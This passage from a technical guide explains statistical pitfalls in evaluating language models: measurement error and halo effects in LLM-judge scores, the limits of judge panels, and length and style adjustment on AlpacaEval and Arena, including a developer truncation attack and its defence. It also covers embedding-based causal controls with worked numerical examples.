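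The other finding concerns responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing enthusiasm. Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Noise explains little of this gap, since correcting for it raises the human figure only to 0.26. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the agreement between models and judges. Contreras suggests that both may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, an evaluator who validates a questionnaire against an LLM judge may only be confirming a shared bias. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.04 with no correction for testing several traits, and self-reports had no clear correlation with the judges' ratings on the other four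 traits.

### Errors that two scores share

Independent random errors in a single control have a predictable effect. In the worked example, they leave the estimate between the unadjusted value and the true one. Errors that two scores share can create an association between the scores even when the things they measure are unrelated.

Suppose warmth and factual errors are unrelated and one judge scores both. If the judge's general impression of a reply is favorable, it gives the reply a higher warmth score and a lower error score. If this impression accounts for 30% of the variance of each score, the scores will have a correlation of −0.30. That is as large as the bias from omitting agreement, and controlling for agreement would not remove it. If the scoring errors were the same size but independent, the correlation would be 0.

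Measurement error shared between two trait scores can also bias the estimated effects when someone else checks the outcome. In the worked example, suppose the warmth and agreement scores each have a reliability of 0.7. If their errors are independent, the false effect of warmth is 0.08. If their errors are identical, the false effect is −0.09, and warmth appears to prevent errors in the outputs, because the warmth score now carries information about the error in the agreement score and the regression uses it to subtract that error. At an intermediate level of shared error, the two biases cancel. An evaluator who does not know how much error the scores share therefore cannot tell even the direction of the bias.

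When a judge's general impression of a reply affects its scores on specific traits, this is called a halo effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by one version of GPT-4o, in which scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor. Some of that overlap may be real, since a careful reply can be better in all three respects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM judges on student essays and found that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in these judges than in trained human raters, so replacing the judge with one person would not necessarily remove it.

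### Why averaging several judges has limits

Averaging removes only the errors that judges make independently. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. However large n gets, this cannot exceed 1/c.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. The panel was worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that accurate judges can share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better reply in 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly gains even less. In *When the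 Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

To see what this does to a control, suppose ten judges score agreement, each with a reliability of 0.7. If their errors were independent, the average would have a reliability of 0.96 and the false effect of warmth would fall from 0.12 to 0.02. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the reliability would be only 0.79 and the false effect 0.09. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it below 0.08. (The 0.56 comes from choices between two replies, so the figure for trait scores could differ.)

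Mixing stronger and weaker judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

### Estimating reliability

Most corrections need an estimate of reliability. The classical method is to measure the trait twice in equally precise ways. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two measurements equals the reliability.

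Two calls to the same judge do not have independent errors. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate. Using two different judges is better, but if their errors correlate at 0.56, two scores with a true reliability of 0.7 will correlate at 0.87, and the evaluator will overestimate their reliability.

Coefficients that need only one set of scores can mislead even more. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten claims and computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a list rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for an answer key with no errors. In simulations with a fixed error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Errors that a judge repeats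 within an answer can raise it. Zhu concludes that learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or deliberately varied prompts.

### Correcting the regression

An errors-in-variables correction uses the reliability to work out what the regression would have shown with the true trait. In the worked example it has three steps:

1. The evaluator observes that the agreement score has a correlation of 0.50 with warmth and 0.42 with errors.
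2. Random error has multiplied both correlations by the square root of the reliability, √0.7 = 0.84. Dividing by 0.84 gives back the true values, 0.60 and 0.50.
3. Warmth and errors have a correlation of 0.30. The corrected coefficient of warmth is (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.

The correction assumes that the errors are random and that the reliability estimate is accurate. Using the overestimate of 0.87 leaves a false effect of 0.08, while using an underestimate of 0.6 overcorrects and gives −0.09. When only one score per trait is available, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes.

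A latent variable model estimates the reliability of the trait scores and the effects of the traits together. The evaluator collects several scores for each trait, and the model treats what they have in common as the trait and the rest as error. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two extraversion scales often predicted behaviour independently of each other, although they are supposed to measure the same trait. This almost never happened with the latent variable model.

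This protection requires more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong confounder and a real partial correlation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting the effect required about 200 observations when the control was measured without error, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4.

The standard model also assumes that the scores share nothing except the trait. If three judges all confuse verbosity with length, the "trait" it recovers will be partly length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by adding separate factors for biases that judges share. The method reduced error in combined judge scores by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks, without using ground-truth labels. For continuous scores, it treats the strongest shared factor as quality by default. If the trait is verbosity, that factor could easily be length. Zhao and colleagues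 suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this default is doubtful.

### Human labels on a random subsample

Another approach makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call it design-based supervised learning:

1. The judge labels every reply.
2. The evaluator draws a random sample for people to label, with a known probability of selection for each reply.
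3. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and other known variables. It makes its prediction for each reply without having trained on that reply.
4. Every reply gets its predicted label. For replies in the human sample, the evaluator adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of selection. If people labelled 5% of the replies, each difference counts 20 times because it stands for 20 replies.
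5. The evaluator runs the regression on these corrected labels.

Suppose the judge reports factual errors in 24% of warm replies and 16% of cold ones. In the random sample, the judge's rate is 6 percentage points higher than the human rate for warm replies and 1 point higher for cold ones. The corrected rates are 18% and 15%, so the gap falls from 8 points to 3.

Even highly accurate labels can need such a correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Yet *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that published studies using text classifiers almost never corrected for misclassification, although 85% reported accuracy measures.

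The method requires that every reply had a known, non-zero chance of being selected for human labeling. Labels that people produced for other reasons, such as reviewing user complaints, don't meet this requirement. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) drops this assumption by using a more trustworthy process to determine the labels for part of the human-labeled sample.

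Egami and colleagues mainly consider errors in the outcome, but the same idea works for a control such as agreement. A linear regression depends on the data only through averages, such as the average of warmth times agreement, and the evaluator can correct each average with the human-labeled sample. Noise in the human labels is a more serious problem for a control than for an outcome. If the human agreement labels had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected regression would return the same false effect of 0.12. To avoid this, two people can label each sampled reply independently. The average product of their labels estimates the variance of real agreement without the error, provided that they do not make the same mistakes.

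## Adjusting model rankings for length and style

Several public rankings of language models now adjust for the length of replies. These rankings order models by how often people or an LLM judge prefer their replies, and both tend to prefer longer ones. The adjustment is again a regression, with the model's identity as the cause of interest and length as the control. Because a program can count words exactly, length avoids the measurement problem that weakens controls such as agreement.

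### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. For each one, the tested model and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) write an answer, and an LLM judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. A developer could raise it just by making a model wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length.

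Their method fits a logistic regression. It treats the log-odds of a win (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, which makes the estimates more precise. In the length term, the method estimates the coefficient φ separately for each model, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a tanh value of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, so padding an already long answer makes little further difference.

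The method computes the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero for every instruction and averaging the predicted probabilities. If the length term for some instruction is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4, the log-odds are 0.2, which is a 55% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4, which is a 40% chance.

Dubois and colleagues tested a length adjustment by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

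| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.8 → 22.0 |

The adjustment works less well for some other models than for the baseline. For Claude 2.1, the gap in win rate between the detailed and concise prompts shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Both gaps narrowed in relative terms because the adjustment raised these models' win rates. Claude 2.1's detailed answers won 2.7 times as often as its concise ones before the adjustment and 1.7 times as often after it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something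 useful. But the adjusted score still depends on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing how long it told the model to make its answers.

The regression also needs overlap between the lengths of a model's answers and the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether each model wrote both long and short answers. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how it performs at equal length, so the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation. According to the paper, this may have happened to one of its own models, whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters during training.

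### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit the adjustment by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejects nearly all of the shortened answers. Because the losing answers are almost always the short ones, the regression estimates a very large φ and attributes the losses to length. It then predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one was 25.9%.

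Their partial defence is regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to the length term. This lowered the attacker's win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely affected honest models.

The attack works because the quality of an answer determines its length. This can also happen without an attacker. If a model writes one line when it can't answer a question and a full page when it can, adjusting for length will wrongly attribute some of the poor quality of its short answers to their length.

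### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

The log-odds that A wins are βA − βB, the difference between the two models' strengths. Fitting all the votes together gives the strengths that best predict them, so Arena can compare two models that never appeared in the same vote. It multiplies the strengths by 400 / ln 10 to get ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should therefore win 64% of the votes between them, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one.

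In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the log-odds:

log-odds = βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headers, list items or bold passages. The method divides the difference between the two values by their sum, then standardises the result. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens produces a larger value when the answers are short. Before standardising, the value is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

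Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other's should win about 56% of the time. A one standard deviation advantage in list items adds less than one percentage point. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates a single length coefficient from everyone's votes. This makes the truncation attack harder, because one model's odd answers can hardly change the coefficient.

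After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and sentiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each model's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and the regression included these labels and the number of emoji. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone kept a strong positive coefficient when Arena removed the formatting features, while neutral and negative tones had negative coefficients. This check is weaker than it seems because, without formatting controls, the tone coefficients can include the effects of any lists and bold text that accompany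 the tone.

In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat negative ones (65%) and neutral ones (54%). Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them and vote for the one that does. In those battles, adjusting for tone would remove credit that a model earned by following instructions.

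### How rankings adjust for style in 2026

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena also publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the default search ranking went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently.

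In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It also added two more terms to the regression, because voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation. Adjusting for screen position is less controversial than adjusting for length, because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality.

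Other rankings use a similar approach. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, and the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard v2 both build controls for length and style into a Bradley-Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also controls for the time an answer takes to load. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, the control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

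The style coefficients vary from one set of votes to another. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a model from the same base, collected votes on the results, and repeated this after the agents had seen the feedback. They applied Arena's method, estimating the coefficients from their own votes (795 in the first round and 1,096 in the second).

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
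|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Small samples explain some of this, since the 95% interval for length in the first round ran from −0.036 to 0.370. Collinearity is probably another reason, as long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. It shows up even in large datasets. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, covering 116 models. When headers were the only style feature in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in headers was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning. Including four other formatting features reduced this to 9.1%. The figure for bold text fell from 27.0% to 19.0% when the other formatting features were included, and to 11.0%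 when the regression also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure.

Ranking models requires only the combined style correction, which collinearity affects less than it affects the separate coefficients. But that correction still depends on which features the analyst includes. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting and 48 places when they controlled for the longer list of features. The longer list moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more.

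### Mediator or confounder?

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator to control for, while Li and colleagues call it a confounder and add that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The regression looks the same either way, but the meaning of the adjusted rating depends on which description is used.

When the cause of interest is the model, length is a mediator, because choosing a different model changes how long the answers are, and their length changes the votes. The raw rating then measures the total effect of choosing that model, and the adjusted rating measures the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through length. Neither rating corrects an error in the other, and a company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason to look at the raw one, as it does when deciding whether to deploy a warm bot.

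The arena picks the models before they write anything, so length can't influence which model answers and therefore can't confound the effect of the model on the votes. Calling length a confounder makes sense only if the cause of interest is the substance of the answers, such as whether they are correct and relevant. Nobody has a score for substance, so the model's coefficient stands in for it. Length then plays the same role as agreement in the warmth example, and the raw rating is biased until the analyst controls for length.

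Leaderboard readers usually want this second interpretation, and it requires the stronger assumption that length is not a result of substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when a question calls for reasoning, a step-by-step explanation can make the answer both longer and better.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, but A explains its reasoning in 80% of its answers and B in 30%, independently of each other. An explanation doubles the length of an answer. Voters don't care about length, but they find explanations useful, and an answer with one beats an answer without one 70% of the time. All other battles are even. Then:

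1. Only A explains in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of battles, only B explains in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the answers have equal length in the other 38%.
2. A wins 0.56 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 70 rating points.
3. Whenever the answers are equally long, each model wins half the time. Style control therefore attributes the whole lead to length, and the adjusted ratings of A and B are identical.

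The adjustment has removed a real advantage. If the extra text had instead been padding and voters simply liked long answers, removing the lead would have been right. Every number in the example would be the same in either case, so we could not tell the two apart by collecting more votes.

Controlling for loading time may also remove real differences in quality. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that they may take the delay as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering also take longer, and the reasoning may improve their answers. Controlling for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. In direct comparisons, thinking versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to make much difference overall.

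Experiments on length are also hard to interpret. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs that differed in quality by design. The better output was nearly always longer, and it won 70.3% of the time. When rewriting reversed the difference in length, it won only 43.7%. If extra length helps either output equally, the better one would win about 57% of the time at equal length, and roughly two thirds of its original advantage would be associated with length. *JudgmentBench* does not treat that part as bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting to a target word count may have changed the quality.

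Ratings can also remain strongly correlated with length after adjustment. In the first round of RSI Arena, models with longer typical answers had higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it. The median answer length of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then rose from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. The gain may be real, if 61 tokens were too few to answer most questions properly, or the style terms may have captured only part of people's preference for length. A model trained by a different agent gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so longer answers cannot explain all of the gains.

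### What agreement with another ranking validates

Dubois and colleagues support their adjustment mainly by showing that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which means the root-mean-square difference in a model's rank fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive.

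Such agreement supports using AlpacaEval as a cheap substitute for Chatbot Arena. It is much weaker evidence that the adjusted score measures quality, because the Arena ranking in this comparison had no style control and people on Arena also favour long answers. Plausibly, the LLM judge had rewarded length more than people do, and the adjustment removed the excess. Removing the influence of length completely might instead have reduced agreement with the Arena ranking, which was still affected by length.

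Arena's AutoEval, a more recent system, trains a reward model on millions of human votes and uses it to judge new models before people do. Its ranking has a correlation above 0.98 with the later human ranking, which makes it useful for predicting Arena scores. But a reward model trained on the votes would also learn any bias in them, so the high correlation cannot show that voters reward the right things.

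Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with four versions of Arena's ranking and seven capability benchmarks. Controlling for formatting slightly raised its correlation with each Arena version and slightly lowered its correlation with each benchmark. For instance, the correlation with Arena's raw overall ranking rose from 0.792 to 0.800, while the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Each of these changes could be due to chance. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because mathematics and coding tests are poor measures of whether an answer to an everyday question is well organised.

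High correlations can also hide large disagreements about individual models. The raw and formatting-controlled ratings on Compar:IA had a correlation of 0.985, yet Mistral Large fell from third place to 24th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. They also call for experiments that vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed, to find out whether that dependence reflects bias or quality.

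## Using text embeddings as controls

The regressions so far control only for features that someone thought to score, such as agreement or length. With a text embedding, an evaluator could control for nearly everything in a text at once. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar content and style get similar numbers. To measure the effect of warmth, an evaluator would compare warm and cold replies with similar embeddings, hoping that they differ only in warmth.

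An embedding that captures everything about a reply also captures its warmth, so no cold reply has an embedding similar to a warm reply's. With a cruder embedding, some warm and cold replies look comparable, but they may differ in agreement or another confounder that the embedding misses.

### How a rich embedding destroys overlap

In a hypothetical log, half of the replies agree with the user. Of the agreeing replies, 80% are warm and 40% contain an error. Of the others, 20% are warm and 10% contain an error. Warmth has no effect on errors, but 34% of warm replies contain an error, compared with 16% of cold ones.

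Weighting can remove this 18-point gap. The evaluator estimates the probability p that a reply is warm, given the controls, and counts each warm reply 1/p times and each cold reply 1/(1 − p) times. Only a fifth of the replies that agree with the user are cold, so each of these cold replies counts five times to represent the whole agreeing group. After weighting, half of the warm replies and half of the cold ones agree with the user, and both groups have an error rate of 25%.

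| Probability that the reply is warm | Weight if it is warm | Weight if it is cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 1,000 |

With agreement as the only control, every reply's probability of being warm is 0.2 or 0.8. Adding an embedding that reveals warmth pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1. Among 1,000 replies with a probability of 0.99, about ten are cold, and each gets a weight of 100. One extra error among those ten raises the group's estimated error rate for cold replies by 10 points. If the probability is 1, there are no cold replies to weight.

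Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, derive a limit on the remaining overlap. If the best possible classifier would misjudge the trait in a share R of texts, then at most R/α of the texts can have a probability of the trait between α and 1 − α. For example, if a classifier recognises warmth from the embeddings of new replies with 99% accuracy, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of replies have a probability of warmth between 0.1 and 0.9. An evaluator can run this check before estimating any effect.

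A richer representation can also do worse in practice. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) used political arguments written by survey participants, some of which expressed intellectual humility. They selected texts so that humility tended to accompany respectfulness, and shifted the readers' ratings so that respectfulness became a strong confounder. Weighting based on simple word counts consistently recovered the true effect of humility, but two methods that learn their controls with a language model did not.

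Tierney and colleagues attribute this to representations that encode humility itself, but their overlap figures support only part of that explanation. For one of the language-model methods, 67 to 85% of texts had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the outcome, compared with 83% for word counts. The language-model method gave at least one text in every simulated dataset a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the weighted estimate could not be computed. But when the researchers capped or discarded the extreme probabilities, the estimates resembled the unadjusted difference, so the representation had probably also failed to capture respectfulness.

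### The doubly robust estimator

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect by combining these weights with a model of the outcome. In the log above, the isolated effect of warmth is 0, and the natural effect is 18 points because it includes the effect of the agreement that accompanies warmth.

Let c be the embedding, or whatever else represents the rest of the text. Let g(1, c) be the outcome that the model predicts for a text with the trait, and g(0, c) its prediction without the trait. The estimate is

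average of [g(1, c) − g(0, c)] + average of [w × (Y − g(a, c))]

where a is 1 if the actual text has the trait and 0 if it does not. The weight w is 1/p for texts with the trait and −1/(1 − p) for texts without it.

The first term is the effect according to the outcome model, averaged over all texts. The second corrects this using the model's mistakes on the texts as they are. Suppose the outcome model ignores agreement and predicts an error rate of 34% for every warm reply and 16% for every cold one. The first term is then 0.18, which is wrong. If the weights do take agreement into account, the second term repairs it:

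1. Warm replies that agree with the user make up 40% of the log. Their error rate is 6 points above the prediction and their weight is 1.25, so they contribute 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.06 = 0.03.
2. Warm replies that do not agree make up 10% of the log. Their error rate is 24 points below the prediction and their weight is 5, so they contribute 0.1 × 5 × (−0.24) = −0.12.
3. Cold replies contribute another −0.09 in the same way. The second term is therefore −0.18, and the estimate is 0.

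If the outcome model is right instead, its mistakes average to zero in every group, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two parts has to be right. Double robustness doesn't help when c leaves out agreement altogether, because both parts are then wrong.

The evaluator can also restrict the average to texts that have the trait. Then every warm reply gets the same weight, and a cold reply's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). A cold reply that had almost no chance of being warm now gets a weight near 0, so only probabilities close to 1 can produce extreme weights. Lin and colleagues recommend this version when overlap is doubtful.

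### Fidelity, overlap and the bias bound

Two measures describe how well a representation works as a control. Fidelity (σ²) is the average squared error of the outcome model, and overlap (ν²) is the average squared weight. Lower is better for both, but improving one tends to worsen the other. With no controls, σ² in the log is 0.179 and every weight is 2 or −2, so ν² is 4. Controlling for agreement lowers σ² to 0.165 but raises ν² to 6.25. An embedding that put every probability at 0.01 or 0.99 would raise ν² to about 101.

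Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from econometrics to limit the bias from whatever the representation leaves out:

bias² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_D²

The evaluator can estimate σ² and ν² from the data. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the omitted information would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which adding that information would increase ν². The evaluator has to assume values for both, because nobody has measured the omitted information.

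In the invented log, we know that the missing factor is agreement. Leaving it out gives C_Y² = (0.179 − 0.165)/0.179 = 0.08 and C_D² = (6.25 − 4)/4 = 0.56. The bound on the squared bias is 0.179 × 4 × 0.08 × 0.56 = 0.032, so the bias can be at most 0.18, which is exactly the bias in the log. The bias reaches this worst case because agreement is the only thing that drives both warmth and errors. An omitted factor whose influence on the trait is not perfectly correlated with its influence on the outcome causes less bias than the bound allows.

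The robustness value is the size of the estimate divided by σν. Confounding cannot change the sign of the estimate as long as C_Y × C_D is below this value. For the unadjusted gap in the log, the robustness value is 0.18/0.85 = 0.21. C_Y × C_D is also 0.21, so agreement is just strong enough to account for the whole gap.

Lin and colleagues also use the robustness value to compare representations, as a single number that balances fidelity against overlap. This is risky because the robustness value grows with the estimate. In the log, using no controls gives a biased estimate of 0.18 with a robustness value of 0.21, while the correct estimate of 0 has a robustness value of 0. An evaluator who chose controls by the highest robustness value would therefore choose the biased estimate.

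### Results on product reviews and weight-loss drugs

The first experiment used Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, so the true effects were known. Lin and colleagues generated the votes from ten word categories in LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words by theme. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time while controlling for two to nine of the others. As expected, adding controls improved fidelity and worsened overlap. The estimates ended up closer to the true effects, although for several categories they did not improve until there were more than about five controls.

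In a harder version with a nonlinear outcome, the estimate for internet slang began to drift away from the true value after six controls, and its robustness value fell sharply, though the confidence interval still included the true value. Adding the last control made overlap much worse. Even a list of nine word categories can therefore contain enough information to make an estimate worse when used as controls. The experiment is a good test of the estimator, but none of its controls were embeddings.

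The second experiment did use embeddings, on Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the benchmark came from a clinical trial. Lin and colleagues compared word lists, four language-model embeddings, combinations of the two, and seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from the posts.

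Every 95% confidence interval contained both the trial result and zero, so the experiment cannot show which representation is best. Judging by the point estimates, the MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap. BERT and RoBERTa, which are the same size, did much better, so the number of dimensions is only part of the problem. Compressing MPNet and RoBERTa to 200 dimensions improved overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the negative estimates of ν² for some representations indicate noise or a failure of the weights.

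The estimate from SenteCon-Empath, a hybrid, was closest to the trial's and among the two most robust. To judge whether its robustness value was high in absolute terms, Lin and colleagues removed relevant categories, such as exercise and healing, and calculated the resulting C_Y and C_D. They also masked drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Omissions of this size could not reverse the sign of the point estimate, so sampling noise is the bigger concern. The trial is also an imperfect benchmark because it enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, while the posts came from weight-loss communities.

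### Removing the trait from the embedding

If the embedding causes problems because it contains the trait, the obvious remedy is to remove the trait from it. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, using texts they generated. They had three open-weight models respond to city council remarks, political advertisements and Reddit comments, and steered the models by altering their internal activations during generation. Each steering run pushed the model towards one feature, such as insults or Marxism, at 25 strengths. This produced 7,500 texts per feature and about 600,000 in total.

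Steering also changes other properties of a text, and the same steering strength can affect one reply strongly and another hardly at all. Feldman and colleagues therefore define the trait by its measured intensity, which is how closely the model's activations align with the feature on average. They compare the top fifth of texts by intensity to the bottom fifth. Unlike steering strength, which the researchers set, measured intensity can be confounded by everything else that changed in the text, so they need controls.

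Raw embeddings fail as controls in these data because a classifier could use them to tell high-intensity from low-intensity texts almost perfectly, which leaves little overlap between the two groups. Lin and colleagues had argued that overlap is a reasonable assumption because no representation captures a whole text.

Feldman and colleagues remedy this by residualising the embedding, which means predicting each dimension from the trait alone and subtracting the prediction. Because the trait is either high or low, the best prediction is the average for that group, so afterwards both groups have the same average on every dimension. A simpler version drops the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most, because it contained most of the information about the trait.

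Their theoretical guarantee has three conditions:

1. Given the residualised embedding, the probability of high intensity stays away from 0 and 1.
2. Among texts with the same residualised embedding, the rest of the text has nearly the same distribution in the high and low groups. The distance between the two distributions is at most δ.
3. A small change in the rest of the text changes the expected outcome only a little, by at most L per unit of distance.

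The bias is then at most 2Lδ. (Their proof actually gives the tighter limit Lδ.)

In simulations with a true average effect of 5, estimates that controlled for raw embeddings were off by 3.9 to 4.3 on average, depending on the model. Estimates that used residualised embeddings were off by 1.2 to 1.6, and dropping the first component lowered this to 1.0 to 1.2. These results exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For those features, residualising every dimension could fail. On the council remarks, it gave estimates that were off by 568 on average, compared with 3.1 for raw embeddings and 1.0 for dropping the first component.

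### What else the removal takes out

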